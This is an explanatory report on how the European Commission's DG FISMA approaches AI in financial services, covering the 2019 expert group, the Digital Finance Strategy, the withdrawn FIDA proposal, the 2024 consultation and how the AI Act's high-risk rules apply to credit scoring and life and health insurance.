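# DG FISMA and the governance of AI in EU financial services

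## What DG FISMA does and how its AI policy began

The Directorate-General for Financial Stability, Financial Services and Capital Markets Union (DG FISMA) is the European Commission department responsible for EU policy on banking, insurance, payments and capital markets. It also covers digital finance, financial crime and EU sanctions. Its political head is Maria Luís Albuquerque, Commissioner for Financial Services and the Savings and Investments Union, and John Berrigan runs it as director-general. The department's profile on the Commission website, *Financial Stability, Financial Services and Capital Markets Union*, listed both in mid-2026.

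The department first dealt with artificial intelligence in the late 2010s as part of "fintech", alongside blockchain and cloud computing. That starting point still shapes its policy. DG FISMA has mostly asked whether existing financial rules fit AI, and has left the EU's general AI law to another part of the Commission.

### Powers and limits

The Commission alone can propose most EU laws, and DG FISMA writes the proposals that concern finance. These go to the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and to the Council, where national ministers sit. Each may amend the text and both must agree on it, usually after three-way talks with the Commission (trilogues). DG FISMA also drafts delegated acts where a law allows them. These secondary rules supplement the law or change its non-essential parts, and Parliament or the Council can block them.

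Other bodies supervise firms day to day. National authorities such as Germany's BaFin license and inspect most banks, insurers and investment firms, while the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Three EU agencies, known as the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), draft technical standards, which bind firms once the Commission adopts them. They also issue guidelines and try to get national supervisors to follow common practices. The three agencies are the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

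If a bank refuses a loan based on a machine-learning score and cannot explain why, DG FISMA can propose a law that requires explanations, publish its interpretation of an existing law that requires them, or ask the ESAs for guidance. Most of its AI policy so far has consisted of choosing among these options. It has no power to inspect the bank's files, order a change to the model or fine anyone.

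The AI Act came from DG CNECT, the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology. DG CNECT also houses the AI Office, which oversees the makers of general-purpose AI models. DG FISMA is mainly interested in how the Act interacts with financial law.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies across the economy and sets duties according to risk. It covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It sets the strictest duties for high-risk systems, requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and places few obligations on most other systems. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it; a bank can be both.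 The European Parliament's *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025), a non-binding resolution, names the two high-risk uses in finance: judging consumers' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Council gave final approval in June 2026 to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed the high-risk duties.

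### The 2019 expert group

DG FISMA's approach to AI took shape before the AI Act was drafted. In March 2018 the Commission published a FinTech Action Plan and called for experts to examine whether EU financial law suited new technology. It chose fifteen people to form the Expert Group on Regulatory Obstacles to Financial Innovation (ROFIEG), chaired by Philipp Paech of the London School of Economics. Most came from banks, insurers, market operators and fintech firms, some were academics or lawyers, and none represented a consumer organisation. The ESAs and the ECB sent observers, and two DG FISMA officials served as the secretariat. ROFIEG published its *30 Recommendations on Regulation, Innovation and Finance* on 13 December 2019.

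The group favoured technology-neutral rules, which apply to an activity such as lending whatever technology a firm uses. Its members argued that a separate rulebook for each technology would make financial law complex and inconsistent. They also wanted activities that create the same risks to fall under the same rules, so that a technology company offering loans would follow the same lending rules as a bank. They still included some recommendations specific to AI and blockchain. They thought older rules might not cover the risk from "black box" AI algorithms, whose decisions neither customers nor supervisors can follow.

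Recommendation 1 therefore dealt with explainability, roughly how well a person can understand how a system reached its output. One of the group's examples was robo-advice, where software picks investments for a client. Any adviser, human or automated, may fail to act in the client's interest. The group thought automation probably made the familiar causes of bad advice easier to deal with but left the client with almost no way to check the parameters behind an investment.

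Data protection law helped only in part. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision can ask for human intervention and contest the result, and the firm must give meaningful information about the logic involved. ROFIEG doubted that these rights would much help a customer who cannot learn why a model rejected her, particularly where the firm itself struggles to explain the decision. Firms also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and supervisors who cannot assess a model may be less willing to accept it.

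The group therefore asked the Commission, with the ESAs, to clarify when financial firms must be able to explain their AI and how they can do so. It wanted the standard to vary with the audience and the use. Supervisors would get more detail than consumers, and a model used to sell to customers would face different requirements from one used to detect money laundering in the back office. The group also wanted ESA guidelines on credit scoring that would cover every type of financial institution. Its report did not supply a test, so a bank could not have learned from it whether it could keep a neural network that predicted defaults well but gave no reasons a borrower could use.

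Other recommendations concerned AI less directly. The group wanted technical expertise among firms' managers and, where appropriate, on their boards. It urged supervisors to watch for herding, since competing algorithms might all steer money into the same exchange-traded funds and worsen a market fall. It asked the Commission to monitor the industry's dependence on a few technology suppliers and to consider certifying or licensing them. It also wanted people to be able to transfer the data that firms hold on them to other providers of their choice.

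The Commission acted first on suppliers and data. In September 2020 it proposed EU oversight of critical technology suppliers, in the law that became DORA, and promised legislation on data sharing. A training academy for supervisors followed in 2022. The Commission took longer to address explainability, which it did mainly through the AI Act's general duties on high-risk systems. For finance, it turned to the ESAs for possible guidance.

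### The Digital Finance Strategy

The European Commission's *Digital Finance Strategy for the EU*, published on 24 September 2020, set the programme up to 2024, with four priorities: to remove barriers between national markets for digital financial services, to adapt EU rules to digital innovation, to create a common space for financial data, and to address the new risks. The principle of "same activity, same risk, same rules" reappeared under the fourth priority.

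The Commission stressed that AI could make prediction cheaper and more accurate, and so lower firms' costs, tailor services and reach people the financial system had left out. In the consultation beforehand, an overwhelming majority of respondents had wanted EU guidance on AI in finance, though for different reasons. Firms did not know how existing rules applied to the technology. Customers feared bias and exploitative profiling, and found AI-based outcomes hard to contest. Supervisors said they lacked expertise and were unsure how to apply specific rules, such as those on explainability.

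In response, the Commission aimed to work with the ESAs to clarify by 2024 how supervisors expected financial legislation to apply to AI. But it would only invite the ESAs and the ECB to "explore the possibility" of guidance, which they could do without publishing any. A leaked draft, described in Agence Europe's *European Commission to unveil its strategy to embrace digital finance*, had scheduled this work for 2021. In the final text, the guidance would come after the proposal for the AI Act, which the Commission planned for that year. The Commission also moved some of the hardest questions out of the financial programme and into its general work on AI. These were conflicts between AI and the GDPR, and the risk that pricing algorithms might collude.

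Only part of this work was delivered. The EBA published a report in August 2023 on machine learning in the internal models that banks use to calculate their capital needs, and ESMA issued a statement in May 2024 on AI in investment services for retail clients. EIOPA was still preparing its opinion on AI governance in February 2025. These documents are useful, but each covers one sector, and the consultation had shown demand for an explanation of how financial law as a whole applies to AI. In November 2025, almost a year after the deadline and despite a DG FISMA consultation in 2024, the European Parliament was still calling on the Commission for "clear and practical guidance" on this. It also noted that supervisors were interpreting the same rules differently.

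### Data sharing and FIDA

The strategy's commitment on data led to a full legislative proposal, modelled on the revised Payment Services Directive (PSD2). PSD2 requires banks to let authorised third parties read a customer's payment account, and start payments from it, when the customer agrees. A budgeting app can therefore access someone's current account, but it has no equivalent right to access their pension or investment funds data.

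The Commission's June 2023 proposal for a Financial Data Access Regulation (FIDA) would have extended the right to savings, investments, pensions and much of insurance. According to Linklaters' *It's complicated*, it covered banks, insurers, investment firms, asset managers, payment firms and crypto firms. At a customer's request, the firm holding the data would have had to pass it in real time to another licensed firm the customer chose. Customers would have managed their permissions through a dashboard, and firms would have joined schemes to agree on technical standards and fees. The Commission also wanted the EBA and EIOPA to write guidelines on using shared data to score consumers' credit and to price life and health insurance, the same uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk.

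The Commission's impact assessment estimated that FIDA would benefit the economy by €4.6 billion to €12.4 billion a year. *AI's Back Door to Finance* (Nolan, 2026) cites this estimate in FIDA's defence. The top of the range is 2.7 times the bottom, which suggests that nobody knew much about how customers and firms would use the data.

Banks and insurers doubted that the benefits would come. Finance Finland, the Finnish industry association, argued in *The Commission makes grand declarations for better regulation* that wider access was not guaranteed to improve services, and called the burden and complexity unreasonable. It wanted the Commission to redraw the framework or abandon it. Firms elsewhere worried about implementation costs, commercial confidentiality and data security. According to the newsletter article *European Commission's Annual Work Programme*, French authorities considered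 the costs unjustified without clear use cases and saw risks to privacy and the EU's digital sovereignty.

Parliament and the Council both cleared the way for negotiations on FIDA in December 2024, according to the law firm Freshfields. Two months later, a leaked draft of the Commission's work programme marked the proposal for withdrawal. The Paypers' *European Commission to reportedly cancel FIDA bill* (2025) quotes the reason given in the draft, "significant burden and complexity for financial actors", and adds that the official version kept FIDA on the list of pending proposals.

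The reprieve ended on 4 November 2026, when the European Commission announced in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) that it would withdraw initiatives that had "failed to secure sufficient support" in Parliament and the Council. Bonini's *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (2026) counts 18 of them. Domain Brief's *Die EU-Kommission will den Entwurf zum Zugang zu Finanzdaten zurückziehen* lists the reasons for withdrawing FIDA: the proposal had been pending for more than three years, no trilogue had taken place since June 2025, and no majority in the Council was in sight. The Commission plans to complete the withdrawal within six months. Its official reason is thus political deadlock, and it did not conclude that open financial data is a bad idea. The association of Germany's cooperative banks welcomed the decision in IT Finanzmagazin's *BVR* (2026) and even presented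 it as a new opportunity for open finance.

Nolan thinks the timing is poor because AI assistants have just created the use case that FIDA lacked. In the United States, customers can already connect ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their financial accounts. In November 2026 the American companies Perplexity and Plaid brought AI-based financial analysis to 17 European countries, relying on open banking rights that cover only payment accounts. Nolan argues that without a legal right to data from other accounts and products, a small European fintech must ask each bank or insurer for it, while a global platform with hundreds of millions of users can negotiate commercial deals.

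The American evidence supports part of this. A US court has suspended the federal rules on access to financial data, and large banks are reportedly keeping AI agents out of customer accounts. Incumbents therefore seem to gain control where customers have no enforceable right. It is less clear that FIDA would have favoured European firms. Under the Commission's original text, an American platform with the right licence could also have requested the data, which is close to what the French authorities feared. Nolan concedes that AI agents could bypass safeguards written for regulated providers.

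### Supervisors' skills

The Commission also responded to the gaps of 2019 and 2020 by helping supervisors learn. The European Forum for Innovation Facilitators (EFIF) dates from 2019, when a joint report by the ESAs called for more coordination among the national offices that deal with innovative firms. Some of these offices run innovation hubs, where a firm can ask how the rules apply to its product, and others run regulatory sandboxes, where it can test the product under supervision. EFIF lets supervisors compare cases, but it does not license firms and is not a training body. In the 2020 strategy, the Commission asked EFIF to set up a procedure for cross-border tests by mid-2021, with data protection and competition officials attending its meetings as observers.

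ROFIEG had recommended the forum as a place to discuss AI and machine learning with industry. It is hard to tell how much AI testing the forum has made possible. In 2025 the European Parliament was still asking the Commission and supervisors to assess whether AI-specific sandboxes and cross-border tests would add anything.

The strategy also announced an EU digital finance platform, a website that would connect firms with EFIF and national supervisors and might later offer data for testing. The EU Data Hub now gives participating firms synthetic supervisory data, which are artificial records that imitate what firms report to their supervisors. Participating firms can use these records to test products and train machine-learning models without access to confidential files.

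The EU Supervisory Digital Finance Academy handles training. The Commission launched it on 24 October 2022 with money from the Technical Support Instrument, an EU fund for reforms in member states, as Agence Europe's *European Commission launches first Academy for digital finance supervisory authorities* (2022) reported. DG FISMA does not run the Academy, which the Commission's reform service set up with the three ESAs and the Florence School of Banking and Finance, part of the European University Institute.

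The Florence School of Banking and Finance counted more than 750 participants in the first year. *Creating a Common European Culture of Digital Finance Supervision*, a profile by the academy itself (EU-SDFA), gives a later total of over 2,000 supervisors from 37 national authorities in 26 member states. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, puts the total at more than 3,000 from 44 authorities, in an account of two sessions on supervising AI that its chief executive led in Florence in March 2026.

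AI has become a larger part of the teaching. The academy's second e-book, the European University Institute's *Digital Finance in the EU* (2025), has nine contributions, and its subtitle refers to guidance through "the AI Revolution". The courses aim for breadth. An advanced course on blockchain, listed in EU-SDFA's *Advanced courses for the Academic Cycle 2025-2026* (2025), ran for four days and required no quantitative or technical background. It is unclear whether a few days in Florence prepare a supervisor to challenge a bank's model. Three years after the academy's launch, the European Parliament still found that supervisors lacked AI-specific expertise and adequate tools to assess advanced machine learning and generative models.

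## The case that existing financial law already covers AI

DG FISMA's case for relying on existing financial law is based on the technology-neutral approach that ROFIEG favoured in 2019. Under MiFID II, the EU directive on investment services, a firm that advises a retail client to buy a fund must check that the fund suits the client, whether an employee or a language model picked it. The department concludes from such cases that finance already has most of the law it needs for AI, and expects the AI Act to supply the rest.

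In 2024 the department held a public consultation and workshops to ask the industry how this worked in practice. The European Parliament broadly endorsed the approach in November 2025 but complained that firms still lacked guidance.

### How the argument works

In the European Commission's *Targeted Consultation on Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector* (2024), DG FISMA acknowledged that financial law does not explicitly target AI, but called that law an important framework for managing the risks of particular uses. An investment firm that trades by algorithm, for instance, must still follow MiFID II and market abuse rules. Banks that assess borrowers fall under the directives on consumer and mortgage credit, and capital rules govern how they manage credit risk. Insurers must follow Solvency II, their main prudential law, and a directive on how they sell their products.

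Most of these laws predate the current generation of AI, and DG FISMA relies on the AI Act to protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*, a written reply from March 2026, says the Act is aimed at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, while financial law is aimed at financial stability. Fimin's *EU AI Act* (2024), a presentation for DG FISMA, explained that financial supervisors would normally enforce the Act on the firms they already supervise, and that those firms could meet some of its duties through procedures that financial law already requires.

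The department also thinks that further rules could do harm. It said the consultation was not meant to lead to new requirements that would duplicate existing ones or stifle innovation. The concern about duplication is understandable, since a bank that already documents its credit models for one supervisor gains little from documenting them again in another format. The evidence that regulation keeps firms from using AI is weaker. The European Parliament found that financial institutions had adopted AI cautiously in order to comply with the law, but it thought unproven customer demand and ordinary concern about risk might also explain their caution.

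The Commission contrasts the two bodies of law too sharply, because financial law also protects customers. The 2024 consultation document named investor protection and transparency among its aims, and the 2026 reply mentions consumer protection rules. This helps DG FISMA's case, since a law that served only stability would do little for a client who received bad advice. But in finance, the AI Act's strictest duties apply only to the two high-risk uses. A customer who uses a robo-adviser or gets a car insurance quote depends mainly on financial law and on general law such as the GDPR, and the claim that existing rules suffice is hardest to defend in such cases.

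### The 2024 consultation

The consultation opened on 18 June 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission targeted consultation on AI in finance* (2024), and closed on 13 September. It had 43 questions in three parts, and the first 32 questions were general. Respondents scored ten possible benefits of AI, such as fraud detection and lower costs, and seventeen challenges, including biased data and difficulty complying with financial regulation. They also described how they used general-purpose models and what data they lacked.

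The second part asked which sector a respondent worked in, then branched into 48 further questions across banking and payments, market infrastructure, securities markets, insurance and pensions, asset management, and other sectors. Seven questions appeared in every branch, covering a firm's uses of AI, the opportunities, the risks, the main barrier, bias, general-purpose AI, and whether the firm built or bought its systems. Some of the other questions were sharper, such as one asking securities firms whether robo-advice from a general-purpose model, which sometimes invents its answers, could ever comply with the rules on investment advice.

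The last ten questions dealt with the AI Act and its relationship to financial law. DG FISMA asked whether firms understood the Act's definition of AI and whether they wanted guidance on the Act's requirements. It asked separately about guidance on what financial supervisors expected, first for the high-risk uses and then for all others. The final question was whether any provision of financial law could impede AI. DG FISMA gave as examples a ban on risk models that are not fully explainable and a ban on fully automated customer service.

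A weakness of technology-neutral law is that a rule can mention no technology and still favour one over another. For example, a supervisor who accepts only fully explainable models in effect favours simple scorecards over neural networks. Whether this is a defect depends on the rule's purpose, since a borrower may need the explanation to contest a refused loan.

In its questionnaire, DG FISMA invited firms to name laws that stood in the way of AI, but it did not ask anyone to name a risk to customers that the law failed to cover. Although respondents could raise such a gap in the open answers, DG FISMA had designed the exercise for organisations that develop or use AI, and many questions made little sense to anyone else. BETTER FINANCE (2024), which represents retail investors, left many of the questions about a firm's own systems blank.

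DG FISMA did not rule out legislation. The cover page carried a disclaimer that the responses would guide the Commission in preparing a formal proposal "if considered appropriate". The Commission also committed to publishing a report on the findings and main trends, "depending on the progress made".

### What firms and investors wanted

The trade associations largely agreed with the department. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME, 2024), which represents wholesale banks, argued that many AI risks are familiar from other technology. Its members manage them with the "three lines of defence", in which business units control their own risks, a separate risk function checks them, and internal audit checks both. The members saw no additional benefit for investors or financial stability in further AI rules for finance. On the AI Act, they preferred principles that apply to every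 industry over guidance specific to finance.

CCIA Europe's *Targeted Consultation on Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector* (2024) gives the view of technology companies, many of which sell AI to financial firms. The association called new legislation "premature" and pointed to model risk management, the procedures banks use to validate and monitor their models. It conceded that existing rules might sometimes fall short and wanted the EU to update them where they did. It compared this to self-driving cars, which might require new vehicle safety standards but not a separate law. CCIA Europe also suggested that regulators develop stress tests for AI systems, so its approach would still give supervisors a good deal of new work.

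Insurance Europe (2024), the federation of national insurance associations, was asked whether it would help to clarify what supervisors expect under financial law. It answered "No" for both high-risk and other uses of AI. It did want clarification of the AI Act. It wanted "risk assessment and pricing" to mean setting premiums, which would exclude the many actuarial and financial calculations that do not concern an individual customer. It wanted life insurance to include only policies that pay on death, and health insurance to exclude accident and critical illness cover. It also asked for confirmation that fraud detection in insurance is not high-risk, since the Act's exception for fraud explicitly mentions only credit scoring.

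Another request concerned the definition of AI. Insurers have long set prices with generalised linear models, which estimate how factors such as age or location affect expected claims. Insurance Europe argued that these models fall outside the Act because they neither act autonomously nor adapt after deployment. The European Parliament later took a similar position in its 2025 resolution, taking the definition to exclude systems that merely speed up or approximate established methods, such as linear or logistic regression.

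The answers to these requests determine how much customers depend on existing financial law for protection. If critical illness insurance is not health insurance for the purposes of the Act, an insurer can price it with AI without meeting the high-risk duties, and its customers must rely on the older rules. The insurers' position on guidance also seems selective, because they welcomed guidance that might narrow their duties but declined guidance that might add to what supervisors ask of them. Respondents to the 2020 consultation had been much keener on guidance.

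Insurance Europe said that AI could be impeded by the product oversight rules in the Insurance Distribution Directive, the customer checks required against money laundering, and above all the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits fully automated decisions with legal effect. It makes an exception for decisions necessary for a contract, but the federation thought authorities interpreted this exception too narrowly for insurance. The federation also saw no clear legal basis for training and testing systems on health data. A provision in the AI Act permits some use of sensitive data, but only to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems.

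The investor group BETTER FINANCE had different priorities. It accepted that MiFID II and the market abuse rules apply to AI, but wanted more clarity about uses beyond the two high-risk ones. In its view, current EU rules focus on whether the firm understands its AI, while the customer whose data the firm processes may understand very little. It wanted regulators to require clear and enforceable explanations and an easy way to opt out or request human review. It also wanted the financial firm to be liable even when an outside supplier built the system.

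The investors' group thought AI could explain complicated products and give people an overview of all their assets, and that an algorithm might seem less conflicted than a human adviser. But it warned that "tailored" advice is not necessarily suitable, because a product can closely match a client's data and still be something she does not need. It also warned about "AI-washing", where a firm markets simple automation as advanced AI.

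CCIA Europe responded to the problem of opaque models by arguing that firms can use AI safely if they test it rigorously, monitor it continuously and explain it well enough for the use in question. This is a reasonable standard for a supervisor, who can demand test results, but it helps a customer less. A model that performs well on average may still have produced the wrong result in her case, and she has to find that out before she can complain.

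### The workshops

Alongside the consultation, the European Commission's *AI in finance workshop series* invited financial companies to three practical workshops in the autumn, which DG FISMA would host jointly with the AI Office, the ESAs and national supervisors. Selected companies were to present their AI projects and discuss recent developments.

The AMF, the French financial markets authority, helped organise the series, and its *Artificial intelligence* (2024) announced online sessions between September and December 2024, with applications open until 26 July. The organisers mainly wanted firms with concrete projects, whether built in-house or with outside suppliers. They hoped to learn from the firms' practical experience and identify the related regulatory issues.

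The format had an advantage over the questionnaire. A bank can write that it has "appropriate human oversight" of a credit model, but if it demonstrates the model, a supervisor can ask what the employee sees on the screen and how often she overrules the result. The format also let the AI Office, which has little to do with banking, and financial supervisors, who often have little AI expertise, hear the same case together. The selection of participants was less helpful, because companies willing to show a project were unlikely to bring their failures, and the call did not invite customers.

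### AI outside the high-risk uses

Robo-advice is a good test of the argument because the AI Act does not class it as high-risk. The consultation document expected only the Act's transparency duty to apply, so that clients would know they were dealing with a machine. Financial law would cover everything else. If a licensed firm's chatbot recommends an expensive fund and invents a low fee for it, the firm has failed its client just as it would have if an employee had made up the number. The firm cannot blame the model, and the supervisor needs no new rule to act because the existing ones are technology-neutral.

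Explanations are harder to bring under existing law. MiFID II requires the adviser to tell a retail client in writing how the advice meets her objectives and circumstances. A language model can write such a statement fluently, and the statement may be accurate, but it may not describe how the system selected the recommended fund. The firm might comply with the wording of the rule while the client still could not tell whether, for example, the system favoured the firm's own products. BETTER FINANCE's demand for enforceable explanations is strongest in such cases.

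The investors' group also pointed out that people already put investment questions to general-purpose chatbots, which tend to recommend specific products when they should give general information. It thought firms should rely for advice only on models trained and tested for that purpose. Technology-neutral law could in principle apply to a chatbot that gives investment advice, but a supervisor would first have to establish that its answers amount to a regulated service and which firm provides it.

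According to Insurance Europe, car insurers can use data from phone apps or in-car devices to monitor how customers drive, and reward careful driving with a discount. This use is also not high-risk under the AI Act, whose high-risk category for insurance covers only life and health policies. BETTER FINANCE warned that pricing models with too much data can overfit, meaning they learn accidental patterns in past records and then misprice new customers. More detailed pricing can also exclude people whom insurers would otherwise have covered by spreading the risk.

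Solvency II would not necessarily stop this, because its main purpose is to ensure that insurers can pay claims, and an insurer that overcharges some careful drivers may still be solvent. The distribution directive is more promising, since it makes insurers oversee how they design and sell their products. The insurers listed it among the obstacles to AI, which suggests that it has some effect. The GDPR gives further protection where no human takes part in the decision, but the case for existing law here then depends partly on a rule that the industry would like interpreted more loosely.

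Sector guidance, such as ESMA's statement on retail investment services and EIOPA's opinion on AI governance, can make the older laws more specific. The division between financial law and the AI Act can also change. The Commission must review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year, and it told Parliament that it can amend the list if there is evidence of other high-risk uses in finance. Collecting that evidence takes AI expertise that many supervisors still lack.

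### Parliament's resolution and the Commission's reply

In a resolution passed on 25 November 2025, the European Parliament judged existing sector legislation "mainly sufficient" for AI in its current form. It thought further laws would add complexity and uncertainty, and it wanted the framework to remain technology-neutral. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, drafted the resolution, which passed with 426 votes in favour, 182 against and 39 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence in financial sector* (2025).

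The words "current form" limit Parliament's judgement to AI as it was then used in finance. Parliament described most of those uses as back-office improvements, and most uses of general-purpose models as still in testing. It did not say that the same laws would be adequate once such systems dealt directly with large numbers of customers. Perplexity and Plaid have since brought such systems to European customers, so the judgement may already need revisiting.

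Parliament attached other conditions to its endorsement, stressing that reliance on existing law requires continuous attention from supervisors, effective enforcement and clear responsibility, particularly where a firm outsources its AI or operates across borders. It also wanted the authorities to watch for gaps that new developments might create. It recognised that nobody had yet assessed the AI Act's practical effects, because the Act was not fully in force. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk duties. DG FISMA's argument relies partly on the Act to protect fundamental rights, and for now that protection is largely still planned.

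Parliament's sharpest criticism was that the AI Act overlaps with existing financial law, with too little guidance on how to interpret the overlaps. It feared that a broad reading of the Act would burden firms unnecessarily. It asked for consistent definitions, warned against requirements that would fall disproportionately on smaller institutions, and said supervisors should concentrate on tangible operational risks rather than theoretical ones. That is sensible advice when supervisors are short of staff, but it is hard to reconcile with the request to watch for future gaps, which are still theoretical.

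In its reply, the European Commission called the sector rules a "robust and technology neutral framework" and read the resolution as strong support for its approach. It agreed that the AI Act should not duplicate financial law, but noted that the two have different objectives. A bank that satisfies its prudential supervisor may not have dealt with discrimination, so there are limits to how far compliance with one law can count towards the other.

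The Commission promised to explain how the AI Act interacts with financial law. Parliament had also asked for practical guidance on how financial law itself applies to AI, but the Commission only took note of that request and said it would keep working with the ESAs on consistent interpretation. The promised guidance would help a bank with a credit-scoring model, but a firm that wants to know how much invented information MiFID II allows from a robo-adviser would probably still have to ask its supervisor.

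There is a similar gap on human oversight. The Commission agreed with Parliament that fully autonomous systems in "high-impact" financial uses should remain under appropriate human oversight. The AI Act requires this for the two high-risk uses. In its reply, the Commission did not identify a rule requiring it for other important decisions, such as investing a client's savings.

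## How the AI Act applies to banks, insurers and their supervisors

Most of the AI Act's requirements for financial firms depend on two entries in Annex III, its list of high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, except systems used to detect financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers systems intended for risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.

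The duties for these uses will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

### Where the high-risk uses begin and end

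The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the most detailed official reading of the two entries. Stakeholders could comment until 23 July, and according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding either. A companion document on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

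The draft defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe. A credit score can be a number, a ranking or a label. The firm that produces the score need not make the decision, so a credit agency's system is high-risk even if a bank or landlord uses the score. The European Commission limits the category to essential services, such as ordinary loans, mortgages, bank accounts and housing. This excludes premium credit cards, holiday loans and borrowing to trade securities, but a provider that relies on the exclusion must show that its system serves only such purposes. Loans to companies are also excluded, even when the owner personally guarantees them.

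Pricing is a harder case. Suppose a bank uses one model to decide whether a customer qualifies for a loan and another to set her interest rate. Under the draft, the pricing model is not high-risk, even if it uses the credit score. If the bank combines the two in one integrated system, the whole system is high-risk. The distinction is weak from the borrower's point of view, because a high enough rate has the same effect as a refusal. To prevent firms from splitting systems to avoid the law, the draft also treats several AI systems that jointly influence an individual decision as one. It does not explain how a supervisor should reconcile that rule with the exemption for separate pricing models.

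The fraud exception does not cover tools against money laundering, because the Commission considers money laundering separate from financial fraud. These tools are still not normally high-risk, because they do not assess whether someone can repay a loan. Such a tool would become high-risk if a bank linked it to its credit scoring and intended it to serve both purposes.

The fraud exception is broad for lending. A system that mainly detects forged payslips is not high-risk, even if its output later feeds into the credit assessment. Point 5(c) has no such exception, so a health insurer's pricing system remains high-risk even if the insurer adds a fraud detector to it. A separate fraud detection system, however, is not high-risk. Insurance Europe, which had asked for confirmation that fraud detection was exempt, would get most of what it wanted.

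The insurers had less success on the scope of health insurance. They wanted to exclude accident cover, but the European Commission includes it, along with sickness insurance, private long-term care cover, personal pension products and policies that repay a loan when the borrower dies. The Commission excludes insurance-based investment products and claims management. An insurer could therefore use AI to reject a cancer patient's claim without meeting the high-risk duties, although it would have to meet them if it used AI to price her policy.

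With a supervisor's permission, a bank can calculate how much capital it needs using its own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default. This is the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. Models used only for this purpose are not high-risk, but banking law also imposes a "use test", which requires the bank to rely on the same ratings in its lending. According to the Commission, a system used for both capital calculations and lending is high-risk, while a capital model that only supplies an input to a separate scoring system is not. Supervisors would have to decide case by case whether a bank has one system or two.

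### Exemptions and profiling

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that falls within a listed use but does not materially influence decisions. The system must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into folders;
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
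- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing files.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. Credit scoring and individual risk assessment for life insurance both do this, so the exemption is of almost no use for the core of either activity and matters mainly for supporting tools.

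A program that copies salaries from payslips into a form does not evaluate applicants, but it profiles them if it also labels them "reliable". Even without such labels, the program may not qualify for the exemption from high-risk classification if the salary goes straight into an automated score, because the European Commission would deny the exemption to parts of a larger system whose joint output materially influences the decision. A provider also cannot avoid the classification by requiring an employee to approve each result, because human oversight is itself one of the duties on high-risk systems.

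Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, though they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but shortened the form.

### The scorecard dispute

All of this assumes that the bank's model is AI. Many lenders use scorecards built with logistic regression, a statistical method older than the machine learning industry. The bank gives each fact about the borrower a weight, adds up the weighted facts to get a total *z*, and converts it into a probability of default, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). If a borrower's total is −2, her estimated risk is about 12%. If a missed payment raises the total to −1, the estimate rises to about 27%. The bank finds the weights by fitting the formula to past loans.

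Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act's definition, under which an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, which weakens Insurance Europe's point that similar models in insurance do not adapt. The definition also requires an AI system to infer, and it is harder to say whether a scorecard does. Its weights come from data rather than from rules that a person wrote, which suggests that it does.

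Like Parliament's resolution, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude methods such as logistic regression, on the ground that they do not go beyond basic data processing. But a credit scorecard predicts how a particular person will behave, so it is debatable whether the Commission meant to exclude it.

If scorecards fall outside the Act, two banks could refuse the same borrower on the same data, and only the one using a neural network would have to meet the high-risk duties. That would fit badly with the principle of technology-neutral rules, although it could be defended because a scorecard is easier to check. Life and health insurers face the same uncertainty. In *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for the Actuarial Association of Europe, Hadjistyllis (2026) expects the classification guidelines to settle whether these insurers'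 pricing models fall within the Act.

### How financial law counts towards the Act

Several derogations in the Act let financial firms meet some of their duties for high-risk systems through financial law. The derogations apply to institutions already subject to EU rules on internal governance, and the Omnibus left them in place.

The most valuable concession is in Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as design, testing and responsibility. A bank that builds its own scoring model satisfies most of this requirement by complying with banking rules on governance. It must still meet the Act's requirements on risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting. Articles 18 and 19 let the bank keep its technical documentation and logs among the records it holds under financial law.

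Under Article 26, a bank that deploys an AI system fulfils its duty to monitor the system's operation by following the governance rules that apply to it, and it can keep the system's logs with its other records. Under Article 72, a financial firm that is a provider may build performance monitoring into its existing procedures. If another EU law, potentially DORA, imposes equivalent reporting duties, Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents under the AI Act only when they infringe fundamental rights.

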